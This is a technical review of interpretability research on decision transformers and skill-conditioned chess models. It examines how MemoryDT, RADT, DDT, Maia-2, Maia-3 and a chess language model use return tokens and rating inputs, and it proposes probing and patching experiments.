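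The return was harder to trace. Bloom changed it at every position, and the logit difference moved between −0.066 and −5.096. Information about the return seemed to accumulate up to the middle layer's MLP, whose output restored 0.87 of the gap, but the output of the last layer's MLP restored none of it. Bloom found this weird and wondered whether it was a mistake.

A score of zero for the last MLP need not be a mistake. Patching that MLP replaces only what it adds to the residual stream, so its score will be zero if it contributes the same amount to the left-minus-right difference at both requests. Whatever the middle MLP adds to the stream is still there at the end, even if the last MLP adds nothing. A score of zero for the whole residual stream after the last layer would have to be a mistake, because that stream alone determines the logits.

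Still, the last MLP might have been expected to help more when the request reverses a turn, because Bloom had found that later layers have more neurons whose output weights align with the logit for moving forward, turning left or turning right, and that the alignment is stronger there. Patching only the path from the middle MLP to the output would show whether that block acts on the logits directly. Bloom did not do this, but listed path patching as a next step.

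Changing the request also altered where the heads read. In the first-layer head above, the observation positions attended to the starting observation at both requests. But at a request of 0, the later return and action positions all attended to the return token in the seventh slot. Every return token contains the same number, so the head must have picked out this one by its timestep. Bloom promised an explanation in a later post, but the next one set the return aside to concentrate on the instruction. (The description of the return input contains another slip. It gives the return's learned vector 128 dimensions and the residual stream 256, but the model couldn't add one to the other unless they matched. The 128 may be left over from the one-layer agent.)

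Both patching results come from a single layout, which is unusual because it is the one with the look back. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a fuller search on GPT-2 small, an early language model. It patched every layer and position across 30 pairs of sentences, then each attention head separately at the final position. The search took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor and recovered a known circuit that carries a person's name to the end of a sentence. MemoryDT is much smaller, so computing time is not the obstacle. But other researchers had already worked out the GPT-2 circuit, so the results could be checked against it, and MemoryDT has no such reference circuit.

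### The missing circuit

A circuit for MemoryDT would have to specify which heads carry the instruction forward, which components combine it with the layout, and how the request reverses the result. Neither write-up provides this. Bloom said in reply to a comment on the second that the investigation treated circuits "like a black-box".

Bloom tried to find circuits before working on the instruction direction, but the update on Manifund reports several negative results, which it attributes partly to the network distributing its processing over many components. In the one-layer agent, by contrast, removing a single head could make the agent walk into a ball. Bloom then moved to sparse autoencoders for language models, leaving the planned circuit analysis of MemoryDT unfinished.

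Later researchers have got further with memory in other kinds of agent. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) studied a recurrent agent, which carries its memory in an internal state instead of looking back over past tokens. It extracted circuits that kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters, and used them to edit the agent's behaviour with an average success rate of 90%. *From memories to maps* (2025) is closer to MemoryDT because it analyses transformers, in this case trained to learn new tasks from experience in their context. It found that they often store intermediate results at the positions of past memories and use them when choosing an action. If MemoryDT did the same, the starting observation's position might hold more than a copy of the instruction by the later layers. Patching that position one layer at a time, in all four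 layouts, could show whether it does.

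## Measuring how larger models use the return token

MemoryDT responds strongly to the requested return, since requesting a return of 0 makes it go to the wrong object. It is less clear how strongly standard decision transformers trained on simulated robots and video games respond. The robot models are about the size of MemoryDT, typically with three layers and around a million parameters, but their tasks are much larger. An episode can last 1,000 steps with a reward at each one, so the return-to-go changes constantly.

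### Requested and obtained returns

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a standard decision transformer on recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The dataset, ant-medium-replay, holds the experience an agent gathered while training to a medium level, so its returns vary widely. They ran 100 episodes at each of several requested returns and tracked the return-to-go, which ends at zero if the agent earns exactly the requested return. For every request, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, so the agent kept earning reward at about the same rate after it had met its target.

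The next test used twelve datasets covering four robots, with seven evenly spaced target returns for each dataset. The targets spanned the recorded returns, excluding the top and bottom 5%. On a scale where that span is 100 points, the decision transformer missed the target by about 19 points on average.

An agent that ignored the requested return would obtain the same return every time, so its average error over these seven requests would be at least 28.6, the error of an agent that always lands in the middle of the range. The decision transformer's error was below 28.6 on ten of the twelve datasets, so the request affected its behaviour in most cases. One of the ten was ant-medium-replay. Tanaka and colleagues describe the obtained return there as constant, but the error was 23.2, which is too low for an agent that never responds to the request.

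The two exceptions were the "medium" datasets for Ant and HalfCheetah, which contain recordings of a single medium-level agent. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the returns in both are extremely unevenly distributed. With so few examples of the rarer returns, the model had little opportunity to learn what they mean.

Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* almost no sensitivity to the requested return on HalfCheetah. They measured an error of 30.9 on the medium-replay dataset, whereas Tanaka and colleagues measured 7.2. The choice of requests probably explains much of the gap. Yang and Zhang requested returns across the whole benchmark scale, on which 100 is expert performance, but the decision transformer's best score on this dataset is about 37.

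The measure is the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily. Suppose one agent meets every request up to 40 exactly and scores 40 for all higher requests. Its error would be about 26.8. An agent that always scores 40 would have an error of about 30.6. The first agent uses the requested return up to 40 and the second ignores it, yet their errors differ by less than 4 points. On this dataset, the measure mostly reflects requests for returns that the recordings never reached.

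### Attention to return tokens

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor match to attention. They examined the first layer of the Ant model at the position of the latest observation, where the model predicts the action. Most of the attention there went to observations and little to return tokens. They argue that because attention weights sum to one, heavy attention to observations leaves little for the return tokens, and information about the requested return nearly disappears.

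Other researchers have made similar attention maps, with varied results. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023), whose analysis inspired this one, examined first-layer attention on Hopper. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a standard model's attention on Walker as uniform, while the later layers of its own variants attend mostly to action tokens. In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer models on the first-person game ViZDoom and found heads that concentrate on key moments, such as firing at an enemy. Those models learned only from expert recordings, so using the return would have done little to improve their predictions.

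An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a token, but not how much the action depends on it. Along a preference direction $d$, token $j$ contributes

$$\alpha_j \,\left(d \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j\right)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and the bracket is what the head would write at full attention. Suppose the observation gets 95% of the attention and would contribute +1 at full attention, while the return gets 5% and would contribute +20 at a high request and −20 at a low one. The observation then adds 0.95 whatever the request, and the return adds +1 or −1. Changing the request shifts the preference by 2, which multiplies the odds between the two actions by about 7, even though the return gets only a twentieth of the attention.

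A head can attend heavily to the return token but write something that doesn't affect the output, or that hardly changes with the requested return. A first-layer attention map leaves out later layers, which may attend to the return token again, and MLP blocks, which may amplify a small signal.

The same caution applies to MemoryDT's attention maps. Lowering the requested return to 0 changed where one first-layer head attended from return and action positions, but not from observation positions. Because the model predicts its action from an observation position, the change could affect the action only if a later layer attended to those return or action positions. At 0.90, the same head seemed to attend from action positions to earlier actions. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom suspected that this might help the model infer which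 agent it was imitating, but did not test the idea.

### Making the model read the return

Tanaka and colleagues redesigned the network so that it could not overlook the return. Their model, RADT, takes the return tokens out of the main sequence. In each layer, observations and actions first attend to one another, and then a separate attention step lets them read the return tokens and nothing else. A learned scaling controls how strongly the result enters the residual stream. RADT also uses adaptive layer normalisation, which lets the return from the same timestep rescale and shift each token's vector $x$:

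$$x' = \left(1 + \gamma(\hat{R}_t)\right) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta(\hat{R}_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are small learned networks, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

RADT reduced the average error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on four Atari games. (The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these are close to the shares of the error that remained, and the detailed results support the figures given here.) Most of the Atari improvement came from Qbert, where the standard model's error was 184 and varied greatly between training runs. RADT roughly halved the combined error on the other three games.

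Tanaka and colleagues also trained versions with some of the parts removed. The table gives each version's error on the medium-replay datasets as a share of the standard decision transformer's error.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attention to returns only | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Separate attention with learned scaling | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
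| Adaptive normalisation only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Full RADT | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On these robots, the way the return enters the network seems to matter more than how much attention it gets. An attention step devoted entirely to returns removed between 1% and 26% of the error, but it should have removed most of it if too little attention were the main problem. Adaptive normalisation, which involves no attention to returns, removed between 41% and 81%. The Atari results are less clear, since neither the attention step nor adaptive normalisation was consistently better alone.

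In Yang and Zhang's tests, RADT's advantage was much smaller, with an average error of 18.6 compared with 21.4 for the standard model. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, RADT's error was 50.2, far higher than the standard model's. Perhaps a network that depends more on the return also fails more badly when the requested return is outside the recorded range. Decision ConvFormer's average error was slightly lower than RADT's, at 17.9. It replaces attention with convolutions over neighbouring tokens, so it has no attention weights to inspect.

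Yang and Zhang train a value function alongside the decision transformer and add a penalty to the training loss whenever raising the requested return leads the model to an action that the value function ranks lower. This reduced the average error to 9.0. Two earlier methods that simply push the model towards high-value actions scored well on the usual benchmark but had the worst errors, around 33 and 34, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent follows the requested return.

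### Do earlier return tokens matter?

Wang and colleagues argue that the return tokens from earlier timesteps are redundant. Each return-to-go differs from the next by the reward in between, $\hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t+1} = r_t$, so the series contains the same information as the latest value plus the past rewards. The latest value is the return the operator wants from that timestep on, and they argue that the past rewards add nothing to what the agent can infer from its observations and actions.

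That last step is an assumption about the task, and it can fail. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other gives nothing. The rewarding lever changes between episodes, the agent can't see which one it is, and an episode lasts two pulls. The recorded agent pulled at random. After a first pull on the left lever, return tokens of 2 and then 1 mean that the left lever gave a reward, so the agent should pull it again. Tokens of 1 and then 1 mean that it gave nothing, so the agent should switch. The latest token is 1 in both cases, so a model that reads only that token will pick each lever half the time, while a model that reads both tokens can choose correctly.

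Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that past rewards can also make learning easier when two situations look alike but give very different rewards. In these cases, they think past rewards belong in the observation rather than in separate return tokens.

The Decoupled Decision Transformer (DDT) runs its transformer on observations and actions only. The latest return then adjusts the final vector through adaptive layer normalisation, just before a small network outputs the action. This could make an agent easier to analyse, because the transformer's computations don't depend on the return currently requested, which can affect only the last few operations.

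DDT raised the average score across nine datasets from 75.0 to 82.6. Almost half of the total gain came from the medium dataset for Hopper, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard decision transformer with all the return tokens masked except the latest. This changed its score by at most 1.5 points on any dataset, and by 0.4 on average.

The masking result supports the claim that earlier return tokens are unnecessary on these robots, but removing them helped too little to show that they harm performance. Most of DDT's gain must come from its other changes, such as bringing in the return through the normalisation layer. The mask may also have let old returns influence the latest position indirectly. In a model with several layers, an earlier observation token can attend to an old return, and the latest observation token can then attend to that earlier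 one, unless the mask blocks this route too.

Wang and colleagues found no difference on the puzzle game 2048, where all three designs scored 0.93. That game can't test the argument, because the agent is rewarded only for creating a particular tile. Until it does, every return token is the same and there are no past rewards to reveal.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, a later paper by the same group, includes harder tasks from Adroit, in which a simulated hand uses a hammer or opens a door, and small changes in the situation can cause large jumps in reward. Adaptive layer normalisation worked well on the walking robots but failed here. A form of attention across the whole series of returns did much better. With the best version chosen for each task, the average score was 53.1, compared with 32.2 for the standard model. The paper's explanation is that the series contains information about events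 that the observations and actions do not make clear.

That counts against the redundancy assumption, but the comparison is confounded. Adaptive normalisation failed even when it combined each return with its observation before the transformer, which kept past returns available. The failure may therefore come partly from how the return entered the model rather than from the absence of past returns. Repeating the masking experiment on Adroit would separate these two explanations.

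### Filtered cloning as a rival explanation

The return token might serve only to identify which episodes are worth copying. Chen and colleagues had already found that cloning only the successful episodes matched the decision transformer on Key-to-Door. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) tested the same idea on robots in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They moved each episode's reward to its final step, kept the 10% of episodes with the highest returns, and trained a small behaviour-cloning model on those.

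The filtered clone beat the decision transformer on seven of nine walking datasets and averaged 78.2, compared with the decision transformer's 75.4. A clone trained on all the episodes averaged 38.7. On two tasks with a robot arm, the filtered clone's average success rate was 89%, and the decision transformer's was 86%. The filtered clone had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

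Discarding the bad episodes before training lowered a decision transformer's average score on the walking datasets from 75.4 to 72.9. This shouldn't happen if the return token only picks out good episodes. Omori and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model can also learn from poor episodes. But overfitting could also explain it, since filtering leaves much less data and over half of the drop came from a single dataset where the results varied widely.

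*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that conditioning on the return matters more than the architecture. It bases this on RvS, a method that keeps the return input but drops the transformer, and matches the decision transformer on most walking datasets with far fewer parameters. Omori and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can also score well without the return input when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, provided someone uses the returns to choose its training data.

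Filtering and conditioning are closely related. An ideal decision transformer imitates the episodes that ended with the requested return, so it acts like a set of clones, each trained only on episodes with a particular return. Unlike a single filtered clone, it can switch between these behaviors when the requested return changes.

Omori and colleagues used one fixed requested return for each robot, so they did not test whether a model can produce different returns on request. The errors reported by Tanaka and colleagues show that standard models can do this to some degree. A fair comparison would require training several filtered behavior-cloning models, each on a different band of returns, and checking whether a single decision transformer matches each one when given the corresponding request.

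### Testing the return token directly

The clearest test is still to vary the requested return while holding the history fixed. For a robot that outputs joint torques instead of logits, the analyst can compare the change in torques with the normal spread of recorded actions. The requested returns should stay within the range that recorded agents earned from similar situations. The output may change abruptly instead of gradually as the requested return varies. MemoryDT, for instance, distinguishes success from failure but not a quick success from a slow one.

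Researchers should run this sweep alongside full episodes, because a tiny change in torque can add up to a large difference over 1,000 steps, and a large change in one action may not affect the return.

Testing the current and past tokens separately takes some care, because the differences between return tokens also tell the model what rewards the agent received. Suppose the last three tokens are 9, 7 and 6. The analyst can add 2 to different parts of the series:

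| Tokens raised by 2 | New series | Past rewards implied | Return still requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 7, 6 | 2, 1 | 6 |
| All | 11, 9, 8 | 2, 1 | 8 |
| Earlier tokens only | 11, 9, 6 | 2, 3 | 6 |
| Latest token only | 9, 7, 8 | 2, −1 | 8 |

Raising every return token changes the requested return but not the past rewards that the tokens imply, while raising only the earlier tokens changes one of those rewards but not the request. If Wang and colleagues are right that the earlier tokens are redundant, raising them should have no effect, and raising only the latest token should have the same effect as raising every token. However, raising only the latest token implies a reward of −1, which may never occur in the task, so an odd response may only mean that the input was unfamiliar. For the same reason, Bloom changed every copy of the return when patching MemoryDT.

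An analyst can then patch activations inside the network, one layer at a time, to find where the return has its effect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, patching in the token of an extra object changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. A late patch on a return token could likewise fail because the information has already moved elsewhere. The analyst can also change the return while holding the attention weights at their old values, to separate the effect of where the heads read from the effect of what they write. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that even a successful patch shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up, not the model's whole algorithm.

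A behaviour clone with the same architecture and training data provides a baseline for what the model would do without a return. Setting the return input to zero does not provide this baseline, because zero is itself a target return, and in MemoryDT it corresponds to failure. Bloom had already trained clones that performed well and proposed studying one alongside a decision transformer.

No one appears to have published this full set of tests on a decision transformer larger than MemoryDT. The closest recent work is on other sequential decision-makers. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) studies networks that plan routes. It uses a probe to find a representation of a future decision, then intervenes to check whether the network relies on it. The same approach would suit the return token. Researchers could train a probe to predict the requested return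 from each layer's activations at the latest observation's position, then edit the activations along the probe's direction to test whether the action changes accordingly.

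## Testing what a skill setting changes inside a model

When an operator asks MemoryDT for a return of 0, it walks to the wrong object. It could not do this reliably without tracking which object is right, so an agent that performs badly on request may still have the information it needs to perform well. But a low request could also make a network stop computing what it needs only for good performance. The most direct tests of these possibilities use chess models, because chess has numerical skill ratings and engines that can judge any move.

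### Levels of skill and kinds of behaviour

Skill conditioning means giving a model an input that specifies how well or in what manner to act. A chess rating or a requested return specifies how well to act, on an ordered scale. A behaviour code specifies a manner of acting, such as following the edges of a maze, and the codes have no order.

*Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (Furuta, Matsuo and Gu, 2021) treats both as summaries of the future. In a recorded episode, the remaining steps $\tau_t$ are known, so any summary $I(\tau_t)$ of them can replace the return-to-go. If the summary is the sum of the remaining rewards, the result is an ordinary decision transformer. The paper's Categorical Decision Transformer uses a histogram of future rewards or state features, and its Bi-directional Decision Transformer uses a second transformer that reads the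 rest of the episode backwards and learns its own summary.

In *Skill Decision Transformer*, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) learned behaviour codes without rewards. The codes are a few dozen learned vectors, and an encoder assigns each state to the nearest one. The transformer receives the current code and a histogram of the codes in the rest of the episode. Because the codes don't indicate how good a behaviour is, Sudhakaran and Risi ran the agent with every code and kept the best result. On one Hopper dataset, the best of 32 codes scored 76, compared with 68 for an ordinary decision transformer, though picking the best code required rewards from the test environment.

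Their analysis of the codes covers the agent's paths, the way the encoder groups states, and the distances between behaviours. *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning* (2024) instead maps codes to the words of the instructions they accompany. It also reports that LISA, an earlier model based on the decision transformer, used only two codes. An analyst should therefore first check which codes a model uses. These analyses describe what a code correlates with, but not which attention heads read it or what those heads output.

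Tracing a code through Skill Decision Transformer would take some care, because the operator only partly controls which codes the model receives. Even if the operator fills the histogram with a single code, the surrounding program recomputes the current code from each state the agent reaches. An analyst could separate the effect of the histogram from that of the current state and its code by changing only the histogram.

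### Given skill and inferred skill

A model can receive a skill level as an input or infer one from the moves so far. A decision transformer can do both. It receives the level through its return token, and one such model, MemoryDT, also seemed to infer from its past moves which recorded agent to imitate.

Chess models let researchers study the effects of ratings and move history separately. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings and a single board position, with no history. Adam Karvonen's chess model receives the moves of the game but no ratings. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), receives both the ratings and the seven previous positions. The history substantially improved its predictions of human moves, as Monroe and colleagues had expected, because earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Maia-3 is closer to a decision transformer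 in that its rating input can conflict with the evidence from earlier play.

### A chess model that imitates weak players

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained *Maia-2*, a network that predicts the moves people made in online chess games, including their mistakes. A player with an Elo rating 200 points above an opponent's wins about 75% of the time. Maia-2 sorts these ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

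A convolutional network turns the board into eight tokens, which pass through two transformer blocks. In each block, the model adds a learned vector for the players' ratings to the queries of the attention heads, so the ratings directly affect only which tokens the heads attend to. A linear output layer, which is the same at every rating, then turns the final vector into a logit for each move.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses Maia-2 to compare two explanations of weak play. The first is that a low rating makes the network represent less of what matters, such as the fact that a rook is under attack. The second is that the network represents these facts equally well at every rating, but their influence on the move changes with the rating.

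Tang and colleagues had found that changing the player's rating changes the predicted move at most 22% of the time, so Jiao and colleagues had to select positions where the rating makes a clear difference. They kept positions where Maia-2 switches from a worse move to the best move as the rating rises, and never switches back. They also required the move at the lowest rating to be a blunder, meaning that it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left about 1.15 million positions.

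To measure what the network represents, they used 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can compute from the board. Of these, 128 concern a single square, such as whether the player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks (one piece attacking two or more), pins, open files and threats to the king. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the weak move failed to deal with at least one concept that the strong move dealt with.

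### Probes that work at every rating

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, rating band and transformer block. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy varied little between ratings. For each concept, the standard deviation across the 11 bands was small, averaging 0.57 percentage points.

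Probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest, so the representation changes only slightly with the rating.

This is good evidence against a general loss of simple board knowledge, but some of the stability is to be expected from Maia-2's design. The convolutional network never receives the rating, and its output enters the residual stream unchanged. If that output already makes an attacked rook easy to detect, a probe at a low rating would fail only if later blocks obscured the information. Probing the convolutional network's output would show how many of the 172 concepts are present before the rating has any effect.

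The concepts are also static, meaning a program can compute them from the current board without looking ahead. Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 for a less static quantity, the chess engine Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, and found it easier to read at higher ratings. Two simpler facts, whether the player has both bishops and whether the player can capture the queen, were equally readable at all ratings. Both are among the 172 concepts.

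The two sets of probes give consistent results for simple facts, but a low rating could still make the network represent less about where a position is heading. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts leave out planning over several moves and long-term judgement.

### Recovering strong moves at low ratings

If the second explanation is right, an analyst could get better moves from the network's low-rating states. Jiao and colleagues tried two interventions on 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. The table shows the share of held-out positions where the model chose the best move.

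| Ratings | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

In the more successful intervention, Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained a separate copy of the output layer for each concept, using the best move as the correct answer at every rating. Because the layer is linear, it can only reweight what is already in the final vector. They conclude that the low-rating vectors contained enough information to choose the better moves.

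But the new layer is trained on the correct answers, using a narrow set of positions. For each concept, Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where the best move acts on that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move will usually be to capture it. A layer could therefore score well by favouring every move to e5, whatever the final vector contains. This would also explain why layers retrained for one concept did worse than the original on other concepts at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues interpret that result as evidence that the recovery is specific to each concept.

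A useful control would retrain only the layer's bias terms, which give each move a bonus or penalty that is the same in every position. Any improvement beyond what this control achieves would have to come from information in the final vector.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained the layer using only states from the highest rating. The model still chose the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200, so the layer didn't need to train on low-rating states. However, the positions were selected because the original model already chose the best move in them at the highest rating, so the extra training could mainly increase that move's lead.

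Suppose the best move leads the blunder by 2 logits at the highest rating and trails it by 1 at the lowest, a shift of 3. If retraining raises the lead at the highest rating to 6 and the shift stays at 3, the best move leads by 3 at the lowest rating. The new layer would then pick the best move at both ratings without using any information that the old layer didn't use.

The other intervention does not change the weights. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the second block's MLP and found the features most closely associated with each concept. They then multiplied up to 20 of these features by between 2 and 20, choosing the settings that most often produced the best move on training positions. This raised accuracy below 1200 to 42.7%. The concept probes' average accuracy rose by only 0.86 points, so the model's behaviour could change without the concepts becoming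 much easier to read.

The comparison with random features, which reached 16.3%, is probably too easy. Most of the autoencoder's 16,384 features are inactive in any given position, and multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so amplifying random features will often do almost nothing. Amplifying randomly chosen active features, or features for a different concept, would be a stricter test. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why stricter controls matter. In another chess transformer, a probe could detect pins and patching along the pin direction changed the output, but controls that included a placebo direction weakened the case that the effect was specific to pins.

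Jiao and colleagues' results indicate that Maia-2 still represents simple facts about the board at low ratings, and that amplifying features linked to those facts often produces better moves. They don't claim to have located the mechanism that adapts the model's play to the rating. That mechanism can't be only in the output layer, which is identical at every rating and produces different moves only when the vectors it receives differ.

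### Which layers a rating affects

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for where the rating has its effect, using the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. Litman ablated each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much each ablation changed the logit of a chosen move. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

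$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

For moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved deeper with each increase in rating. In the eight-layer network, the total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces.

The shift occurred mainly because later heads had a larger effect, while one head in layer 2 (counting from 0) contributed about the same amount throughout. Suppose the layer-2 head always contributes 0.6 and a layer-5 head grows from 0.2 to 0.8. The average depth then rises from 2.75 to about 3.71. In Litman's knight forks, the contributions of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four- to eightfold and made up 30% of the total at a rating of 2500.

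Greater confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift, because blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper while becoming less likely. But Litman measured the logit of one move at a time, and a head that raises every logit equally doesn't change which move the model chooses. Some of the measured effect may therefore be irrelevant to what the model plays.

These findings make it harder to choose between Jiao and colleagues' two explanations. Their fork concepts cover positions where a piece already attacks two others, while Litman's forks are moves that would create such an attack. If later heads help find these moves mainly at high ratings, the network may represent possible moves less fully at low ratings, even though it represents the current board just as well. This is a guess, because Litman inferred what the later heads do from their attention patterns.

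Maia-3 would also be a better model for repeating the concept probes. Maia-2's convolutional network processes the board independently of the ratings, but Maia-3 attaches them to every square's token at the input, so all of its board processing depends on them.

Where the effect appears may also depend on how engineers add the skill setting. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze a strong chess network and trained an added branch to adjust its play according to a written prompt, which could include the player's strength. The largest adjustments came in the last layer and the output stage. Siu and Istead note that this fits their design, which starts every adjustment at zero and encourages the early layers to stay close to the original. The smaller early adjustments still seem to add up, since the adjusted and original representations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.55 before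 the last layer.

### A chess model that infers the players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained language models on the written moves of 16 million online chess games. The models predict the next character and never receive the board or the players' ratings. Estimating the players' skill should still help them predict moves, because strong and weak players choose different ones.

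Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer model and 69.3% accurate on an untrained network of the same size, because the moves contain clues to skill that random weights preserve. Training therefore made skill easier to read from the activations, raising accuracy by about 21 points. Comparing the trained model with guessing instead would put the gain at about 40 points.

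To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this skill vector to the residual stream should make the model play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Karvonen tested this in 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. The figures below are for the 16-layer model and count a draw as half a win.

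| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The often-quoted 2.6-fold improvement, from 16.7% to 43.2%, applies only to games that began with 20 random moves. From the standard starting position, the vector added less than 3 percentage points. Karvonen also reports the best results among several intervention settings, which may slightly overstate the gains.

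Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like bad play, so the model predicts more bad play. In support, the skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. But the probe was trained only on ordinary human games, so it is less reliable on these.

A commenter on Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggested that random openings might make any match more even. To test this, Karvonen played two levels of Stockfish against each other. The stronger one won 81.2% of the time with or without 20 random opening moves, and in a second pairing random openings increased the stronger player's advantage. The drop in the language model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7% therefore needs another explanation.

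The vector reversed about half of that drop. The rest may come from unfamiliar positions, which the model could misread or handle badly whatever skill it infers. Subtracting the vector gives results that are harder to interpret, because almost any large enough disturbance makes a model play worse. Karvonen limited this risk by requiring at least 98% of moves to remain legal, but adding a random vector of the same size would give a clearer comparison. The right size for an edit may also depend on the length of the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that edits to a chess transformer should become exponentially weaker as the input gets longer.

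Karvonen's experiment shows that the model's weights can produce stronger play than the model displays after a random opening. It does not show that the information needed for that play was already in the activations, because the skill vector might have caused later layers to compute it. Jiao and colleagues' probes test this directly, but only for static facts.

### Low returns in decision transformers

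Together, these studies suggest that a decision transformer given a low target return may still represent much of what it would need to perform well. Neither study tested one, so this is still a hypothesis, and the chess results might not carry over.

A decision transformer's recorded failures may differ in kind from a weak chess player's. Weak chess players are still trying to win, and their moves depend on the same threats that stronger players notice. A model has to track those threats to predict which ones a weak player will miss. But if a decision transformer's low-return recordings come from an agent acting almost at random, it can predict those actions well without working out which action is best. MemoryDT's recordings contain many such actions, yet it goes to the wrong object when asked for a return of 0, so at least some information about the right object remains in the model at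 that setting.

The skill implied by a return-to-go also depends on the point in the episode. A return-to-go of 1 may be a poor result at the start and the best possible near the end, whereas a chess rating stays the same throughout a game. This is another reason to keep the history fixed when comparing requests.

In a decision transformer, it is better to probe for something the network has to compute, such as the correct turn in MemoryDT, than for a fact that can be read from the observation's own vector. That vector doesn't depend on the requested return, so the fact will probably remain readable when the requested return is low, as the simple board facts did in Maia-2.

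An analyst could train a probe for the correct turn at a request of 0.90 and apply it at a request of 0, where the agent usually turns the wrong way. If the probe still identified the correct turn, the network would be representing that turn separately from its planned action. If the probe identified the wrong turn, it had probably been detecting the planned action at 0.90 too. If its accuracy fell to chance, the low request might have stopped the computation or moved the result to a different direction. A new probe trained at a request of 0 could help distinguish these two possibilities.

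## Finding memory, goals and hidden rules without a return token

Many sequence-model agents have no return or skill input for an analyst to change. Their goal may be in the prompt, come from training, or have to be inferred from the episode so far. The same tools still apply, but it is easier to overstate the findings. A map represents how places connect, and a memory carries information forward from an earlier step. To show that a network represents a goal, a researcher should be able to change the representation and send the agent to a different destination from many starting points. A change that only makes one action more likely shows an action tendency. MemoryDT's instruction feature is a memory that is close to a goal, since reversing it usually sends the agent the other way, though only at one junction.

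### Maps in maze-solving transformers

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each maze begins with a list of connected pairs of squares in random order, with a semicolon after each pair. The start and target squares come next, followed by the shortest path between them. The goal is therefore in the prompt, and the model learns only from successful paths.

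The larger of their two main models, with about 9.6 million parameters, was trained on mazes with forks. On new 6-by-6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths obeyed the walls, so at least 15% of its paths reached the target but went through a wall.

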